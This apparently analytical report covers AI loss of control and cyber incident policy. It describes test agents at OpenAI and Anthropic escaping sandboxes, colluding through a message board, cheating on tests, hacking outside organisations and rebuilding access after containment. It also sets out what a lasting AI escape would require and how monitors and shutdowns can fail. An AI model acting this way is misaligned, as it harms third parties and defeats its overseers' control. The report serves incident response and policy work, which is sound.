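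Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test environment at 2:00 and enters another company's server at 2:20. An alarm goes off, and at 2:50 the operator ends the run, cancels the agent's passwords and confirms that it left no copies.

| Definition | Is this loss of control? |
|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | Yes, because the agent bypassed containment |
| EU code | Unclear, because the operator failed to direct the agent but managed to shut it down |
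| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, because regaining control was quick and cheap |
| Severity and persistence | A deviation, provided the harm was small |

For a security team, it is most useful to treat this as a serious unauthorised action. The other company needs to respond to a break-in, but the agent is no longer running, so nobody has to search for it.

That answer would change if the agent had started a copy on a rented server, because ending the original run would not have stopped the copy. It would also change if no alarm had gone off, because even an operator with a working off switch has to notice what an agent is doing before having a reason to use the switch.

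### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has agents exploit software flaws to find a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without open internet access, but could get software packages through an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet before breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI took much longer than an hour to notice. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

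The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198. Many agents had already obtained their answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the automatic scorer to reject that answer. They were wrong about how the scorer worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

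Most of these agents were supposed to work alone, but they used the package service as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

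The agents also influenced one another's judgment. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another wrote "GO" on the message board, which the first took as authorisation. Others recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the activity earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices around this time |
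| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package service offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 8 July | A day after the tests resume, agents find a new way onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
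| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related models |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one remaining version that it had missed |

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to stop the tests and six days to stop all known work with the model. But by then the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days, and 54 days had passed since the first unauthorised access.

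This case came closest to loss of control with the repair of 5 July. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found, but the managers in charge of the response did not realise that agents were coordinating through the service. The agents soon rebuilt their message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key and program code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off the first model would not have been enough, because another model could continue its work. OpenAI also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

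The incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", was a long series of unauthorised actions that continued after a first attempt to contain them. The second attempt worked, so the incident does not meet the international report's definition of loss of control.

### Anthropic's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched a larger set of transcripts and counted four incidents in total.

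The agents in the July disclosure did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines with internet access, although Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. In one incident, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one, extracted credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

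In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, whose security systems removed it about an hour later. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. A quick shutdown may keep an incident from becoming loss of control but still come too late to prevent harm to the victims.

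Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to operational failures than training failures. This assessment is fair for the research model in the third incident, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

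Claude did not copy itself to other computers in any of these runs, so they were not cases of loss of control. But the earliest took place in April, and Anthropic did not identify them until 24 July. When it disclosed the break-ins, it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed them.

### What a lasting escape would require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has the ability to undermine human control, it has a tendency to use that ability, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* discusses a type of system that might one day have the necessary abilities. This "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" could run cyber operations as well as a sophisticated criminal group. Its operators could lose control because it pursued the wrong goal,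 because an adversary exploited it, or because several agents failed together.

To stay out of human control, an agent would need at least five things:

1. **A reason to continue.** The agent doesn't have to hate people or want freedom. A misdirected goal, such as passing a test by any means, is enough. Many goals also give an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot complete its task once someone has switched it off.

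2. **Access.** It needs a way out of its assigned environment and into other systems. The July incidents showed that agents can find one, sometimes through flaws nobody knew about and sometimes through a connection that people had left open.

3. **Computing power.** A frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware. An escaped agent would have to copy its weights and run them elsewhere, or keep using its developer's computers without anyone noticing. Renting hardware takes money and often proof of identity. Mythos 5 had trouble with a much smaller purchase: it tried several ways to raise money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one.

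4. **Persistence.** The agent must survive the loss of any one server or account. That means setting up infrastructure of its own, coordinating its copies and finding enough resources to keep them running. OpenAI's agents managed some coordination, but the model depended on OpenAI's hardware, so the company could switch it off.

5. **Resistance to shutdown.** It has to avoid detection and adapt when defenders respond. Some agents in the OpenAI incident tried to alter records of what they had done, but Greenblatt reports that they were trying to make their cheating look legitimate and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

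A lasting escape is much harder than a break-in because an agent must meet all five requirements. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would meet all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). But the requirements are related, so improvement in one ability may help an agent meet several of them. For example, an agent that is good at breaking into servers can use that skill to gain access, obtain computing power and find places to hide.

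METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI companies' internal agents would start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored them. The report concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

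The July incident is consistent with that forecast. OpenAI's agents ran for days without the company understanding what they were doing, but they could not survive a determined shutdown. Companies took part in METR's assessment voluntarily and could have withdrawn without the public knowing, so the assessment may have missed weaknesses at companies with more to hide.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that nobody has shown an AI system staying out of human control against serious efforts to stop it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall evidence as only "weakly plausible". They rated the evidence for autonomous replication, which Good Ancestors lists as a main route to loss of control, as "speculative", and the two available studies had conflicting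 results. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

The real incidents do not settle the matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that they use in their public products. OpenAI later repeated its test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that these could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security fundamentals still determine the outcome. On this view, companies should properly seal and monitor their test environments, and talk of escaping AI distracts from that work.

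The sceptics are right that there is a large gap between escaping containment and remaining outside it. They are less convincing when they treat a containment failure as evidence that the risk is low. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still found flaws in the service connected to it. A real loss of control would also require containment to fail, so this case is relevant evidence even if the agents were only optimising for a better score.

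The research evidence is weak for two further reasons. Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025, which predate the models involved in the July incidents. They also note that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to obtain responsibly. To prove that an agent can survive on the open internet, a researcher would have to release one, then try and fail to recover it. The rating "weakly plausible" therefore describes the strength of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the event.

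Assessments from early 2026 are already out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. A few months later, OpenAI's agents pursued a shared attack for several days. The report also describes a sceptical view that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, but in December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

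The evidence supports preparing now for AI systems to escape control briefly, and treating a lasting escape as a serious possibility, though nobody has demonstrated one yet. Estimates of its probability vary widely, partly because experts disagree about how soon AI systems will gain the abilities they still lack for it.

### Does it belong in a cybersecurity framework?

One argument for including loss of control is that its victims would need to detect an intrusion, isolate their systems and restore their data, which cybersecurity frameworks already prepare them to do. Good Ancestors warns that an escaped system could compromise critical infrastructure, spread across networks and defend itself against attempts to regain control. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers. Hugging Face had to respond without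 waiting to find out whether the attack came from a criminal, a state or somebody else's test.

Many of the useful controls are familiar. After the incident, OpenAI stressed least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication, and warned against relying on any single control. Cloud companies could make it harder for an AI system to escape for long by checking who rents their computers and watching for stolen accounts.

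The case against inclusion is that these measures come too late. Only the developer can change how a model behaves, secure its weights and monitor it during training, so giving a water company a duty to prevent loss of control would mostly produce paperwork. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and no measure at Hugging Face could have given OpenAI that warning.

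Some lawmakers have therefore made developers responsible for addressing this risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU code makes loss of control one of four risks that providers must always assess. Pistillo (2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a proposed US federal law among the measures that would require developers to assess and reduce such threats. Uuk and colleagues also warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence. This concern applies to national cybersecurity frameworks, which still have to get organisations to install patches.

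Both arguments are sound, but they concern different stages of an incident. Rules for developers are the right way to prevent an escape, while a cybersecurity framework can help victims notice and contain one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its approach on the difference between recovery that is extremely costly and recovery that is impossible. Backups, isolation plans and agreed authority to disconnect a network can reduce the cost of recovery, but they offer little when recovery is impossible, so even good response plans cannot replace controls on developers.

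This division does not hold when a government runs the agent itself. Just Security describes a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 that creates a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. An agent that went beyond its target could damage bystanders' systems or provoke a military response from another state. Just Security therefore recommends that any such agent have built-in controls for restraining it or shutting it down, and that its operators be trained to use them. A government that adopts such agents becomes an operator, and its cyber strategy has to cover what happens if the shutdown fails.

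## When an AI failure counts as a cyber incident

A company may handle a software fault and a cyber attack under different plans, so somebody has to decide which one has happened. The decision can also determine whether the company must tell the government. The decision was easy for Hugging Face, because outsiders were running code on its servers. It was harder for OpenAI, because its own models had broken its rules.

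### Two American definitions

US law defines an incident for the purposes of federal information security, and NIST uses the same definition for cybersecurity incidents in general. An event qualifies if it does either of the following:

- It endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, actually or imminently, and without lawful authority.
- It violates a law, a security policy, a security procedure or an acceptable-use policy, or imminently threatens to.

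In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The US government responded in October with a second definition, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency) and CISA (2026). The new category's full name is "SI control incident", after "super intelligence", the term US documents now use for AI. An SI agent is any generative model connected to software that lets it act through tools, including an assistant that books gym classes, so the name does not imply superhuman ability.

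A control incident has four elements:

1. One or more agents take an action.
2. The action is significant.
3. It is uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.
4. It compromises a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the task or to keep people in oversight of the agent.

The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit. Implicit limits cover cases such as the false police tip, in which Anthropic had not told its model to stay away from forms. An agent can cause a control incident without breaking a written rule or affecting anyone outside the organisation.

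NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, which have an AI system as their source, from cybersecurity incidents, which have a system or a piece of information as their target. One event can be both. When Anthropic's test agents broke into three organisations, Anthropic had control incidents and the organisations had cybersecurity incidents.

Other events are harder to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. This looks like a control incident. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems, so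 the only basis for also calling it a cybersecurity incident would be a breach of the website's rules.

Five months earlier, NIST had proposed a broader category in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The paper divided AI incidents into those where AI is attacked and those where it is misused or malfunctions. The second group included criminal use of a model, hallucinations, and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. The October definition covers only part of that group. For example, a hallucination that breaks none of the operator's limits is not a control incident, however much damage it does.

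### Near-misses

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. Suppose an agent that is supposed to work offline tries to contact an outside server, and a firewall blocks the attempt. The firewall worked, but the operator can learn from the attempt what would happen if it failed.

The older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident has no separate category for near-misses because it already includes imminent danger. If an engineer stops an AI agent just before it wipes a customer database, the event may count as a near-miss under the October guidance but a full incident under the legal definition.

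A foreseeable risk is also much easier to establish than an imminent one. Anthropic's test machines had internet access by mistake, and anyone who noticed this before an agent used it could reasonably have recorded a near-miss. A laboratory that applied the term strictly might record thousands of near-misses. These records would help find weak controls, but comparing laboratories by their counts would penalise those that searched most thoroughly.

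### Why a hijacked agent counts as instructed

When an agent follows an instruction planted in an email, the agencies call its action instructed because the instruction came from an adversary, even though the action goes against the operator's wishes. They treat a deliberately backdoored model the same way, and exclude both as the primary cause of a control incident.

The distinction makes sense because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. After a prompt injection, the operator has to find the planted text and look for an attacker. If nobody planted anything, the operator has to ask why the agent went beyond its task and whether other copies will do the same. Raunak and Cihon had likewise listed prompt injection among attacks on AI, along with model theft and data poisoning.

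The operator cannot choose the category without knowing the cause. If Maya's assistant sent her invoices to a stranger, the event would look like a control incident until somebody found the bakery's hidden text.

The agencies also describe the category inconsistently. A press release from NSA (2026) defines control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". A hijacked agent fits this summary, but an agent that gets around its monitoring in a laboratory and harms nobody may not, even though it meets the full definition.

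Instructions from other agents also complicate classification. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated until another agent, not the operator, wrote "GO" on their message board. The action is better read as uninstructed. If the second agent counted as an adversarial source, agents could change how a control incident is classified merely by giving each other orders.

### Five cases under both definitions

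The table gives the most natural classification of each case. The payment in the last row involves no attacker.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database during a freeze | Probably | Yes |
| The gym assistant cancels a stranger's booking | Probably, for the gym | Doubtful |
| A planted email makes an agent send out confidential files | Yes | No |
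| A criminal uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital | Yes | No |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator did not authorise | Usually not | Yes |

The agent deleted the database without being told to and broke an explicit freeze, so this is a control incident. Incompetence would not change that, because the definition does not depend on skill. The deletion may also be a cyber incident, since it made information unavailable. This is in doubt because the agent was using access its user had given it, so it may not have acted "without lawful authority". However, if the freeze counts as a security procedure, breaking it is enough to make this a cyber incident.

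**The gym booking.** The assistant changed a record it had no right to change, which affects the integrity of the gym's data, though a lawyer for Andrew could argue that the booking system let every customer do the same. Under the control definition, asking whether he could move up the waitlist was not an instruction to remove somebody, and most people would agree that there was an implicit limit against doing so. It is unclear whether a place in a fitness class is "significant", because the agencies set no threshold and list severity scores as future work. Of the five cases, only this one could plausibly fall under neither definition.

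A hijacked agent that sends out confidential files causes a straightforward loss of confidentiality. This would also be a control incident only if the agent did something significant that the attacker had not asked for, such as deleting its own logs to complete the task.

When a criminal uses an agent built on an open-weight model to attack a hospital, the criminal is the operator, and the agent is doing what its operator wants. If the agent then attacked a second hospital against the criminal's orders, the criminal would have had a control incident. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) of NIST asks what guidance suits an incident in which only the attacker uses AI. The hospital's existing guidance probably covers most of what it needs.

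NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident outside the cyber domain. If an agent with valid access to a company's bank account buys something it should not, the purchase is not a cyber incident, because the payment record is accurate, every system works as designed, and the company's purchasing rules are not security policies. It becomes a cyber incident if the agent gets past a spending limit built into the software.

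The classification of a payment incident depends on its cause. The procurement fraud, in which an attacker gets an agent to approve payments, is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. The payment in the table is classified the opposite way, even though the two could look identical on a bank statement. A company that sends cybersecurity incidents to its security team and control incidents to its AI team therefore needs both teams to start work before it knows which kind of incident it has.

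### The ten practices

The October guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The practices draw on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and many would be sensible for any computer system.

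**Prepare** has two practices, technical controls and organisational readiness. Least privilege, network restrictions and drills are familiar. The additions deal with what an agent might do on its own initiative:

- Operators give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and its limits.
- They use infrastructure only once where possible, and restrict agents' communication with each other to intended channels.
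- They look for places where an agent could persist, especially by copying model weights or running a model unmonitored.
- They write a control policy with set responses to defined scenarios, and have software enforce it.
- They assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

The agents' message board and leftover key in OpenAI's July incident illustrate the second and third items.

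The agencies recommend preparing for incidents with severity scoring, external auditors and a reporting channel for outsiders. According to Johnson, critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on auditors from a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established security firms.

**Detect** covers monitoring for unexpected activity, then validating and securing the monitors. Protecting logs from intruders is old advice, but the monitor is now often another AI model. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Because models can share blind spots, an organisation needs to test whether its monitor catches bad behaviour.

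**Respond** consists of collecting evidence and shutting down undesired activity. In these cases, good records are also the only way to tell whether anyone instructed the agent. Shutdown is more complicated than disconnecting an infected laptop, because an operator can overlook a version of the model, as OpenAI did.

The single practice under **Recover** is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. This goes well beyond ordinary recovery because the restored agent may itself try to break containment again, as OpenAI's agents did after the July repair. The guidance also recommends that executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

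Under **Report**, organisations should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. This departs furthest from normal practice because it applies to the organisation whose system caused the harm. Cyber reporting rules usually apply to the victim, since few attackers would report their own attacks.

### Duties to notify

The NIST workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body about an event that meets a set threshold.

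The United States does not yet have a complete reporting system for control incidents. After the visa applications came to light, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that a few days later it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a disclosure process. The next day, the agencies published their practices, which make notifying the government voluntary. A firm that wanted to obey the White House would still have had to guess which incidents were serious enough to report.

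The main pending law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours once the final rule takes effect. In late September 2026, Poireault wrote in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) that the rule was likely to move forward soon, but that key details were still uncertain.

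That duty will miss some AI failures. If a water company's own agent uses valid access to open a valve without permission, the company may have a control incident that it does not clearly have to report as a cyber incident. Victims also cannot report a break-in they have not noticed, as happened in at least two of the Anthropic cases. In cases like these, the developer may be the only one who can give notice, which is a good argument for requiring it to do so.

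### What the guidance offers victims

In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices neglect victims and leave them dangerously exposed.

The criticism is partly justified, because the guidance is for developers and testers, and victims appear in it mostly as people to contact or hear from. A victim in Hugging Face's position, unsure who was behind the attack, would want to know who to call and whether the agent had left accounts or keys that another agent could use.

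NIST's SP 800-61 already gives victims general advice on incident response, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Robert Saul, who manages customer incident response at Amazon Web Services, argues in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026) that every phase of the usual process needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. In *Thought for the week* (2026), Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives his impression that few organisations have updated their plans for AI incidents, but he cites no survey figures.

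NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its incident response guide. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. Clearer responsibilities may help victims more, because a revised guide is of little use to a company that cannot find out whose AI agent is on its network.

### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

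European regulators are asking whether existing law covers incidents during tests. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October 2026 how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the tests fall outside the EU's AI Act because it excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. This exclusion fits OpenAI's case well, since most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased research model.

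However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which under the Act means deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI had meant them to stay in a sandbox. The Commission would have to argue that an accidental escape can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. It would have an easier case against tests of models already on sale, because the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market.

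## Estimating how likely and how severe each risk is

A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend guarding against each kind of AI failure. Planners can estimate flood risk from how often a river has burst its banks, but they have only a few years of incidents involving AI agents, and the worst outcomes have never happened, so they have to rely largely on expert judgment.

### How the UK scores a national risk

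The British government has a standard method for comparing very different dangers. Officials assess them in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publish a shorter version called the National Risk Register. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the number of risks at 95, including pandemics, power cuts and cyber attacks.

Officials score a risk in three steps:

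1. They write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after they have ruled out highly unlikely extremes. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives the reason: without such a scenario for every risk, officials might compare the best case of one with the worst case of another.
2. They estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For attacks, the estimate combines the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability.
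3. They rate the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the ratings into one impact score.

The table shows the bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). Likelihood and impact are separate scales, so a risk can score 5 on one and 1 on the other. The last column gives an Australian survey's names for the same numbers of deaths.

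| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost | UK name for impact | Australian name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Minor | Limited |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions | Limited | Moderate |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | Moderate | Significant |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions | Significant | Severe |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

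Officials then plot the risks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. In one new scenario for 2026, an attacker installs destructive malware in a water company's control systems, and recovery takes several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government considers this 5–25% likely and rates its impact as moderate.

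AI itself is not on the matrix. The UK government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and considers probability scores less effective for such risks. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate government register of AI risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Australian survey therefore applied the British method to a subject that British officials had chosen to assess differently.

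### The Australian AI Legislation Stress Test

The Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey Good Ancestors published in August 2025, asked 64 experts about five AI threats. For each threat, it asked whether current government measures are adequate, how likely the threat is to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

"Moderate" harm started at nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost. Nine deaths count as "limited" in the British register, so comparing the two documents by their labels will overstate the AI risks.

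The table shows the results Good Ancestors reported. "High impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs, and "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

| Threat | Harm at least 55% likely | High impact | Catastrophic impact | Current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent errors | 71% | 48% | Not stated | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
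| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

These percentages are shares of experts. The 71% for agent errors means that 71% of the experts thought the chance of harm was 55% or more, not that the chance of harm is 71%. Small differences between rows mean little, since the gap between 77% and 74% is about two experts.

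Most of the experts expected agent errors to cause harm, but only about half thought the harm would be high. Few thought loss of control was likely to cause harm, but more than half thought any harm it did cause would be catastrophic.

The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as their top priority. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) gives their overall estimate as a 40–50% chance of harm, with 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in costs a year. This category included help with biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, so the figures may be higher than the experts would have given for cyber attacks alone. Good Ancestors nevertheless used them in a submission on cybersecurity.

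Good Ancestors gives some of the costs per year, but its severity scale does not mention the period over which to count harm. A loss of A$200 million a year could therefore count as A$200 million or, over five years, as A$1 billion.

### Three rankings from the same answers

A planner can use these answers to rank the threats by multiplying likelihood by loss, by using scores from a risk matrix, or by looking only at the worst case. The example below compares three of the threats, using the middle of each likelihood range: 65% for agent errors, 45% for dangerous capabilities and 15% for loss of control, which The Strategist puts at 10–20%.

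The losses are round numbers within the range that the experts' answers suggest. For loss of control, A$20 billion is the bottom of the catastrophic band, which has no upper limit.

| | Agent errors | Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood over five years | 65% | 45% | 15% |
| Loss if it happens | A$100 million | A$10 billion | A$20 billion |
| Expected loss | A$65 million | A$4.5 billion | A$3 billion |
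| UK likelihood score × impact score | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Rank by worst case | Third | Second | First |

Dangerous capabilities rank first by expected loss, and loss of control ranks first by worst case. The two tie in the risk matrix, which multiplies likelihood by severity. Plotting likelihood and severity separately, as the UK government does, would not settle the order either, because dangerous capabilities are more likely and loss of control is more severe. Agent errors rank first by likelihood alone.

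Modest changes to the inputs also change the order of the risks. If a loss of control would cost A$30 billion, its expected loss would equal that of dangerous capabilities. Using the UK's two-year period for attacks, and assuming a constant rate, a 45% chance over five years becomes about 21% (1 − 0.55^(2/5)). That lowers the likelihood score for dangerous capabilities from 5 to 4 and breaks the tie in favour of loss of control.

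A more serious problem is that the survey's likelihood question was about moderate or greater harm, while its severity question was about the harm if it occurred. The 15% for loss of control is therefore the chance of losing at least A$20 million, but the calculation treats it as the chance of losing A$20 billion.

Nobody asked the experts what fraction of harmful losses of control would cost A$20 billion. If only one in 100 did and the other 99 cost A$100 million each, the average loss would be A$299 million, and the expected loss would be about A$45 million (15% of A$299 million). Loss of control would then rank below agent errors, whereas in the table its expected loss is about 46 times that of agent errors.

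Multiplying would be reasonable if the experts had described the typical severity of events that caused at least moderate harm. But the question was about "potential" severity, and some experts may have imagined the worst plausible event. The scale also included "limited", which would not make sense as an answer if the harm had to be at least moderate.

The same mismatch weakens The Strategist's comparison of loss of control with pandemics. The UK's 5–25% estimate for a pandemic refers to a catastrophic scenario in which up to half the population falls ill, whereas the Australian experts' 10–20% estimate for loss of control refers to an event that might kill nine people, or kill nobody but cost A$20 million.

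### The Delphi study's higher threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The study covered 24 kinds of risk from a classification developed at MIT, and each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own field.

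Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. This avoids the stress test's mismatch because the experts estimated how likely each level of harm is.

The threshold for catastrophe was also far higher, at more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The difference is smaller than it looks because the stress test covered only Australia. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 3,300 would be in Australia.

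| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

Misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's, is the closest of these categories to loss of control. The estimate for it is about as high as the stress test's estimate for loss of control, even though the stress test's threshold was only nine deaths or A$20 million. The categories and countries differ, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how.

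The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks also covers outcomes that meet the threshold through financial losses alone, so it is not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at US$10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. Cyberattacks are probably more likely to cause a catastrophe through huge financial losses than through mass death.

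Another way to test the estimates is to combine them. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Still, an expert who finds 85% absurd has reason to reconsider the individual estimates.

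Specialists in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasters in the tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite gave probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for a much larger catastrophe than the Delphi panel considered, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Their forecasts therefore do not show how much the panel may have overestimated.

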